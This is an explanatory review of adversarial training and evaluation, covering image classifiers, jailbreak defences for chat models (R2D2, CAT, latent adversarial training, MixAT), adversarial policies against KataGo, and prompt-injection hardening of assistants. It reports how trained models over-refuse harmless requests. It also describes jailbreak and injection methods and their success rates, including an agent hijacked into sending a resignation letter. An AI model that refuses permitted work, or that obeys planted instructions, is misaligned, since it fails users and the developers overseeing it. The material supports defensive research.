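The application should determine the tests. Kang and colleagues give the example of ad blockers that recognise ads by their appearance. Advertisers try to evade them by altering the ads' pixels, and can recolour, warp or overlay an ad but can't rotate the user's screen. For a camera in a car, patches, fog and unusual angles matter more than tiny changes to every pixel. Standard ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests are still worth running for comparison with published models.

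Testers should keep some types of perturbation out of training and tuning, to get an idea of how the model will cope with attacks that nobody has thought of. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve eight of their 19 attacks for the final test and leave the other eleven for tuning. Related attacks should stay in the same group, because a model trained on red patterns and tested on slightly different red patterns would look better prepared than it is.

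Tests need to cover a range of sizes for each type of perturbation. In their transfer study, Kang and colleagues suggest starting at a size where training on the attack barely reduces accuracy, and stopping where accuracy has dropped substantially even with such training, or where the changes start to confuse people. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, some attacks looked stronger than they were. Showing people a sample of the altered images at every size is a useful way to check that the images still fit their labels.

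For each perturbation type, the tester should run at least one attack that uses gradients and one that doesn't, because a model can have usable gradients for one type and misleading gradients for another, as the MNIST networks do. If attackers could plausibly combine perturbations, such as a small rotation and added noise, the tester should try the combination too.

The report should give clean accuracy, accuracy for every perturbation type and size, and the share of images the network classifies correctly under all the attacks. It should also mark which types the network was trained on. A mean alone is misleading. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network of Maini and colleagues averaged 41.3% accuracy over the three norms but withstood all the attacks on only 15.6% of images. The MSD network averaged 55.1% and withstood them all on 47.0% of images. The gap between the networks was therefore about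 14 points in mean accuracy but 31 points in accuracy under all the attacks.

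## Training chat models against adversarial prompts

An attacker can send a chat model any text, whereas an altered picture has to stay recognisable. The usual aim is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give help it has learned to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Most adversarial training against jailbreaks uses gradient-based attacks, which need the model's weights. Ordinary users don't have the weights and instead reword a request, paste in a long text or try again. The training is therefore useful to a developer only if robustness to gradient-based attacks carries over to these methods.

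### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can only swap one token for another, not change it by 8/255, so they can't take small steps along a gradient. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

Chat models also lack an agreed perturbation set. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts attacks on classifiers, which make bounded changes that preserve the input's meaning, with attacks on chat models, which allow any input that leads to a harmful output. Adversarial training makes a classifier's output more stable around each image, whereas in a chat model it restricts what the model will write.

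A classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, but a chat model's reply has to be judged for harmfulness. Researchers usually have another model do the judging and report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the target model carries out. The judge that Mazeika and colleagues trained agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a different judge and estimated that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false alarms. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their ranking depended on how it measured success. A difference of a few percentage points in attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

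An ordinary user who attacks a chat model has only black-box access. They see just the reply, but they can ask for another one. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and the tries are independent, ten tries produce at least one harmful answer about 18% of the time. *MixAT* (2025) found that more randomness hardly changed the average success rate of attacks on an adversarially trained model, but made at least one harmful answer in ten tries more likely.

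### The training objective

Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer h. The inner problem is to find the version of the request that makes the harmful answer most likely:

x̂ = the prompt in N(x) with the highest p(h | x̂)

N(x) is the perturbation set, and the three main methods differ mostly in how they define it. The outer problem is

min over θ of E[ −log p(y | x̂) + log p(h | x̂) ] + E[ −log p(r | q) ]

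The first term makes the safe answer more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary questions q with good answers r. Without it, the model can reach a low loss by refusing everything.

In adversarial training for image classifiers, the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. For chat models, the attack searches for a prompt that produces one particular harmful answer, so it can miss prompts that produce other harmful answers.

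The second term has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. For example, when p(h | x̂) falls from 0.1 to 0.001, log p falls from −2.3 to −6.9. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that this term tended to dominate, and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues almost switch the term off once it falls below a cutoff, which is −5 for most models. Mazeika and colleagues instead used −log(1 − p), which fades out without a cutoff as p approaches zero, but Xhonneux and colleagues got a worse trade-off with it.

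### Searching over tokens

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), trains on real token sequences. It creates attacks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens, usually one that looks like gibberish, to add to the request. One search took 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to repeat for every training example.

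R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. In every round it picks eight, improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights, and then updates the model. Every 50 rounds it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Like "free" adversarial training, it carries attacks over from one update to the next. Training still took 16 hours on eight A100 processors.

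The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Zephyr 7B was trained from the same base model with similar code, but without R2D2.

| Attack | Access to the target | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG token search | Weights | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Request with no attack | None | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | None | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewords the request after each refusal | Replies | 70.0% | 57.5% |
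| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | Replies | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| TAP prompts made against GPT-4 | None | 88.4% | 66.8% |

An attacker who used GCG with full access to the weights failed on every request, while an attacker who had never queried the model succeeded on two thirds of them. A tester who ran only the white-box attack would have reported perfect robustness. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have long since been surpassed, but the experiment is one of the clearest examples of a white-box score that is a poor predictor of robustness to black-box attacks.

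GCG keeps the original request and adds tokens to it, so a fluent rewording lies outside its perturbation set, just as a rotation lies outside an ℓ∞ limit. That is enough to explain this result without gradient masking. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

The improvement over Zephyr also overstates how much training on attacks helped, because Zephyr's developers hadn't trained it to refuse harmful requests. Part of the gain comes from learning to refuse at all.

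### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid searching over tokens by attacking their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the network. These numbers can vary continuously, so the attack can run PGD on the embeddings of the request, with an ℓ2 limit on the change to each token's embedding. For Zephyr, the limit was 0.075 times the average length of an embedding. Ten steps took 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for each of R2D2's attacks.

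The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any text, so no user could send them. Researchers hope that a model that withstands them will also withstand real prompts with similar embeddings. On a small set of Gemma models, the loss under the embedding attack and the loss under GCG were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). Training Gemma with the same objective but no attack gave it almost no robustness.

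Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions. The first, CAT, uses the objective above. The second, CAPO, needs no ordinary questions. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and uses the loss

(g − 1/(2β))²

where g measures how much training has shifted the model from the harmful answer towards the safe one, in log-probabilities. With β = 0.25, the target for g is 2. The ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful one's should then be e², or about 7.4, times as high under attack as in the original model without an attack. The loss also rises if g exceeds the target, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

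These are some of their results, as attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Long prompt | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| With CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 85% | 97.5% |
| With CAT | 5% | 40% | 0% | 65% |
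| With CAPO | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 90% |

Robustness to embedding attacks carried over well to token-search attacks, but unpredictably to PAIR. On Phi-3-mini, CAT gave no protection against PAIR, while CAPO stopped it completely.

Training with a single attack step lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, slightly more than training with ten steps did. But single-step training can mask gradients, which GCG relies on, so this result needs checking with an attack that doesn't use them. Xhonneux and colleagues ran one of the usual checks for masking on the standard versions. They removed the limit on the embedding attack, and it broke every model.

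### Perturbing activations

In latent adversarial training, the attack directly alters some of the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, instead of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Altering the activations may trigger those abilities even when no one has found a prompt that does.

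Casper and colleagues had introduced an untargeted version for language models, in which the attack only pushes the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead push the model towards a specific harmful answer. They run PGD on four layers at once, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each, and alter only the prompt positions. In their comparison, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

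The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs for the two trained versions. Refusal training uses the same kind of examples without any attack. The training in the last row adds attacks on both embeddings and activations.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Long prompt with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
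| With both attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. None of these four attacks appeared in training. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, while adding the training attacks made it less vulnerable than the original model. The fully trained model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training took nine times the compute of refusal training, whereas R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much on Llama 2.

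### Combining rewording with embedding attacks

In the mixed method that *MixAT* introduced, another model rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and PGD then alters the embeddings of the reworded version. The perturbation set therefore contains a small region around each rewording instead of one region around the original request. Half of the training batches use the original request as the starting point, because models trained on too few original requests became worse at refusing them.

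*MixAT* also compared the methods on Zephyr 7B, running seven tests (six attacks and the plain request) on each of 40 harmful requests. "At least one" is the share of requests on which any of the seven succeeded, the same joint count used to test image classifiers. The last column covers 250 harmless requests from XSTest that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Training | GCG | Persuasion | PAIR | Human templates | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
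|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Token search (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Activations | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Persuasion only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Mixed | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
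| Mixed, plus GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on either token search or persuasion left the model open to the other. The mixed method did much better against both, although its training did not include GCG. With only 40 requests, the true rate behind its 15% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

Generating new attacks during training mattered as much as it does for images. When *MixAT* instead generated all the attack prompts in advance, using the original model, the "at least one" rate doubled on Zephyr and rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

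The activation row may be unfair to that method, because *MixAT* had to train its own version for Zephyr and had trouble tuning it. On Llama 3, the version that Sheshadri and colleagues released had an "at least one" rate of 40.0% and answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests. The mixed method had a rate of 25.0% and answered 40.0% of the requests, so it was more robust but refused many more of them.

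The same attack on the same model can also give very different results in different papers. Mazeika and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 57.5% of the time. Xhonneux and colleagues give 60% in their table but 40% in their text, and *MixAT* reports only 7.5%. The sets of requests differed somewhat, and prompt formatting, the attacking model or its budget may explain the rest of the gap. A low success rate for a rewording attack could mean only that the attack was weak.

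### Harmless requests refused

This training can make a model refuse harmless questions, and standard benchmarks can miss the problem. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. But researchers usually run MMLU without chat formatting, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that this formatting made R2D2 far more likely to refuse. With it, the model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests.

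R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests based on their grammar. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and it refused harmless commands too, even one asking for a story. It answered the same request when Xhonneux and colleagues phrased it as a polite question. They therefore recommend testing with harmless requests that have the same grammatical form as the harmful ones.

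Newer base models didn't remove the problem. With the mixed method, Qwen2.5 32B withstood all seven tests on 92.5% of harmful requests, but the share of XSTest requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. It still answered 90% of a simpler set of harmless requests, so the unnecessary refusals mostly affect people whose questions sound dangerous, such as someone asking how to kill a computer process.

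*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports much less over-refusal with a different approach. It learns which of the network's attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) to adjust and by how much. Trained only on plain harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks and had an over-refusal rate of 10.3%. Adding GCG prompts and human-written jailbreaks to the training data changed these figures only slightly, to 96.6% and 10.1%. The defence therefore carried over almost completely to attack families it hadn't been trained on. But those families were all known beforehand, and an attacker who studies the defence may find others.

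### Long prompts and conversations

Attackers can fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests to get the target model to continue the pattern. Training on embeddings or activations protected well against this in the small tests above. Xhonneux and colleagues used 64 such examples per prompt, and in their tests R2D2 did worse, failing on 42.5% of requests.

These attacks consist of a single message. In a real conversation, the user can react to each answer and approach the harmful request gradually, so a defence's success against long prompts is only weak evidence that it will work in long conversations.

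### Human testers

Before today's chat models, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training with human attackers in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to filter a story-writing model, blocking any continuation in which a character got hurt. They had contractors write passages that described an injury but got past the filter, and added these to the training data. They then added automatic paraphrases of the passages, followed by examples that contractors wrote with the help of a tool. It used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words that most affected the score, and suggested replacements.

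| Time to find one new failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The benefit was about the same with and without gradient information, unlike in many of the image experiments. Performance on ordinary stories didn't suffer. Both before and after training, the filter missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries in a random sample, though it also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

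Doubling the time is an improvement, but 44 minutes of work would not deter a determined attacker. The contractors' later examples also made the filter look safer than it was. They tended to involve milder or only implied injuries, but when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with the tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they used different strategies.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve newer defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks exceeded 90% against most of the defences. One of the twelve, Circuit Breakers, trains a model on attack prompts to stop jailbreaks. An attacking model that learned from the target's responses by reinforcement learning succeeded against it on 100% of the HarmBench requests. The same method reached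 98% against RPO, which protects a model by adding optimised text to the prompt, and a gradient attack reached 96%.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. This reverses the usual advice for images, where the gradient attack PGD is the natural first test. Over 500 people also attacked models in a competition, mostly by hiding instructions in material the model reads. On a subset of these tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time.

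The twelve defences did not include R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues blame the failures of Circuit Breakers and similar defences on training against fixed or weak attacks, and accept that training against attacks optimised as the model trains can give real robustness to attacks of the same kind. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence against the methods in this section. But Sheshadri and colleagues managed to jailbreak their own Llama 3 models by hand, although they found it relatively difficult.

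### Larger models and larger budgets

Making a model bigger doesn't reliably make it more robust. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reached the same conclusion in 2026. But Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were more robust, which they attribute to the models' safety training.

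Most of Howe and colleagues' experiments used text classifiers, such as spam filters, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Using classifiers made attack success easy to measure and let them compare models of many sizes. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 examples with GCG and added them to a growing pool of adversarial examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach a given level of robustness.

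Robustness from training against GCG carried over to BEAST, a weaker black-box attack that also adds tokens to the end of the text. It carried over less well when GCG placed its tokens slightly before the end, although larger models were more robust to this than small ones. No model was reliably robust when GCG placed them at the beginning. Since moving the same attack to the beginning was enough to defeat the training, it is not surprising that the robustness carried over poorly to a complete rewording.

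Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. For a model of fixed size, if the defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own compute. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. This forecast depends on the attacker continuing to use the kind of attack the model was trained on. Against a new kind of attack, the defender's extra compute gave even less protection.

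## Training game players and tool-using assistants against adaptive opponents

If attackers respond to adversarial training with a new kind of attack, the defender can train on that attack too. Researchers have studied several rounds of this process in programs that play the board game Go. AI companies now run similar rounds on assistants that read web pages and email, where attackers can plant instructions.

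### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of opposing stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code when this research began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead at possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

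Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights or gradients. The researchers call this grey-box access, but by the definitions used for image classifiers it is a black-box attack with unlimited queries.

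The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But a new adversary trained against the protected version exploited a different weakness and won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

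The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. An ordinary opponent would capture the small group inside the ring first. The adversary loses even to amateurs. KataGo's results against it improve only slowly with more search. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

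The attack also worked with less access to the target program. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

### Training KataGo on hand-made positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

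In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo with the same kind of access. The table gives the additional training each adversary needed, in days on one V100 processor, and its win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The first adversary started from scratch, and the others started from an earlier adversary.

| KataGo version | Time spent training on ring positions | New training for the adversary | Adversary's win rate |
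|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 GPU-days | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% |

Even counting all earlier training, each adversary took only 9% to 13% of the compute that had gone into the KataGo version it attacked.

Training on a known attack worked well against that attack. After KataGo's developers added positions from the December 2023 adversary to its training, that adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. But the next adversary won 75% of games, and still won 56% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. It also needed much less new training than the previous one. Tseng and colleagues think the previous adversary learned slowly because of its long training schedule, so the difference doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat.

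They also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet learned the ring attack. It found another weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving. KataGo played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. They then trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

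After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, the first of which was the original ring adversary, but it did not usually beat the next one. Two other adversaries were trained separately, without using the intermediate versions of KataGo. The second column below gives each adversary's total training compute as a share of the final KataGo's.

| Adversary | Share of KataGo's compute | Win rate, 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
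|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Separate, from an early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Separate, from the original ring adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

All three still used ring attacks, and their groups differed in size and shape only in ways that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo had learned to resist particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea behind them.

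The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which made the KataGo versions they attacked look robust. But the ninth adversary beat all of those versions, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

The defended KataGo also lost 66% of games to the original when both used 4,096 visits. Training on the adversarial games may have caused some of this loss, but Tseng and colleagues had also simplified KataGo's usual training.

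Tseng and colleagues also tried a different architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which might evaluate the safety of a group from small patches of the board and so get a large ring wrong. They trained a vision transformer from scratch, which reached roughly top human level with 32,768 visits. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but after further training the adversary won 78% even at 65,536 visits, so convolution is not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may seldom have to defend a ring.

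### Teaching an assistant to ignore planted instructions

An indirect prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a web page, email or file to redirect the assistant reading it. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is honest. For example, the user might ask for a summary while the attacker wants the assistant to forward private messages.

SecAlign, a method from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, trains a model on simulated injections. Each example contains a user's request and some accompanying text with an unrelated instruction inserted. One sample answer, w, follows the user's request, and the other, l, follows the inserted instruction. The loss is

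−log σ( β · [ log( p(w)/p₀(w) ) − log( p(l)/p₀(l) ) ] )

where p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the right answer twice as likely and the hijacked answer a thousand times less likely. The loss then falls to 0.38.

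The inserted instructions are simple and don't adapt to the model as it learns, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that this training could also badly damage a model. SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the text, and a large Llama model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. Its completion rate on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that require tools, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

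Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning instead, and uses the original model's answers as training examples. The same Llama model then completed 84.5% of the tasks. That increase seems specific to this model, since Qwen3.6-27B fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. Across eight tests of usefulness, Llama's largest drop was 2.7 percentage points.

Fixed attacks hardly ever succeeded after this training, but an adaptive white-box attack often did. These are the attack success rates on the Llama model:

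| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent, fixed attacks | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, GCG token search with the weights | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The last two rows use the same benchmark, so testing with only the fixed attacks would have missed nearly all of the remaining risk. Chen and colleagues say the model also remains vulnerable to the search-based attacks of Nasr and colleagues, and that "PI [prompt injection] is not solved".

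### Training Gemini on generated attacks

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks optimised to succeed. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they built the training data:

1. Write many conversations involving different tools and fictional private data.
2. Run automated attacks to find injections that make the model leak the data, and use these to generate thousands more.
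3. Produce a safe answer to each by adding a warning to the prompt, and keep only answers that ignore the injection and do what the user asked.

They fine-tuned the model on these answers and added reinforcement learning. To test the model, they ran attacks that each used its outputs to search for one injection that worked across many conversations. The attacker had to extract a passport number through an email or calendar tool, and only the email tool had appeared in training. TAP and Actor Critic generate injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of tokens.

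| Adaptive attack | Tool | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The new model nearly stopped Beam Search but did much worse against attacks written in ordinary language, especially with the calendar. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability to follow instructions made the language attacks more effective, which would hide some of the benefit of the training.

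Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust on a fixed test. Injections made for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, even though the test used tools that had not appeared in training.

Adaptive attacks can also fail when the defence isn't robust. Shi and colleagues had earlier tried three attacks on each of eight other defences for Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 cases, injections made for the undefended model did better than injections adapted to the defence. The researchers suspect something like gradient masking, so testers should try transferred injections as well as adaptive ones.

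Shi and colleagues noticed no loss of usefulness, and Gemini 2.5 scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard. Chen and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they compared the same model before and after training.

### Letting an attacking model learn

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for the company's browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection several times before settling on it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed and uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

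The attacker steered the agent into harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one case, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent a resignation letter instead. OpenAI released a retrained agent in response, but did not report how often attacks succeeded before or after retraining. It expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

Researchers are also automating the repeated rounds. *CoDeL* (2026) uses the same family of search algorithms as KataGo to develop injections, then trains the assistant on both attacked and clean conversations. *CoER* (2026) also evolves the attack and the defence together.

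### What training and other safeguards contribute

Companies add protections around the trained model. Filters scan for injections or suspicious actions, and restricted permissions limit what a hijacked assistant can do. For example, OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and users can keep it logged out of their accounts.

In the Gemini tests, the most effective addition was a simple warning against revealing private information, placed after the retrieved text. With the calendar tool, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained Gemini 2.5, and 6.2% after Shi and colleagues added the warning. It succeeded 10.8% of the time against the older Gemini 2.0 with the same warning, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning. The warning could also stop an assistant from sharing information that the user wants it to share.

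Anthropic has published more recent figures of this kind. Anthropic gives the browser results for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports those for Opus 4.6 from February 2026. VentureBeat also reports the coding figures for Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and the blog post *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* gives the browser figures for that model. All of these tests used strong attacks, most of them adaptive.

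| Model and setting | Attack success, model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Safeguards helped in every row, but by very different amounts. The rows aren't comparable, and the higher browser figure for Opus 4.8 may reflect a harder test. The "model alone" column reflects all of the model's training, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed. The figures also don't separate the effect of filters from that of permission limits.

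Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The news site The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate within 100 attempts would be about 99%. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks consistently while remaining weak against others.

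Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, improved greatly on the 2025 figures. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0%. Still, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and an attacker who invents a new method may succeed more often than the attacks in the test did.

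### Whether each round makes the next attack dearer

In Go, whether defences increase the compute needed for an attack depends on how much search KataGo uses. The early-passing attack took about 20 GPU-days to train. After a rule against early passing was added, the next adversary needed 164 GPU-days, about eight times as much, to beat KataGo playing without search. Later versions of KataGo trained on ring positions for over a year, but the figures show no steady rise in the compute needed to attack them.

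In the nine-round experiment, the first round's adversary trained for 238 GPU-days and reached opponents with 1,024 visits. The ninth trained for 1,005 GPU-days and reached 512 visits, so the compute required rose by a factor of at least four, though the rounds had different stopping rules. The separate adversary that started from an early checkpoint needed much less compute at low search. It won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit an undefended KataGo.

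Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This doesn't necessarily favour the defender, who had to train the adversaries too in order to have attacks to train KataGo on, while an outside attacker needs only one adversary that works.

There are no published figures on how the effort needed for an equally successful attack on an assistant changes over several rounds. The Gemini results allow a rough estimate for one round. TAP found its best email injection after 2,700 queries to Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 to Gemini 2.5, so the search took no more queries on the newer model. But the injection worked about half as often on Gemini 2.5, so an attacker would need to reach about 1.9 times as many users for the same number of successes. With the calendar tool, the factor was only 1.06. Adding the warning raised it to about 16.

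Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 costs less than $10, so having to send 16 times as many messages might not deter an attacker who can automate them. Companies have some advantages that KataGo's developers lack. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against an exact copy for months. OpenAI's attacking model, by contrast, can read reasoning that the company hides from outsiders, and OpenAI can replace the agent for all its users as soon as it has trained a better one.
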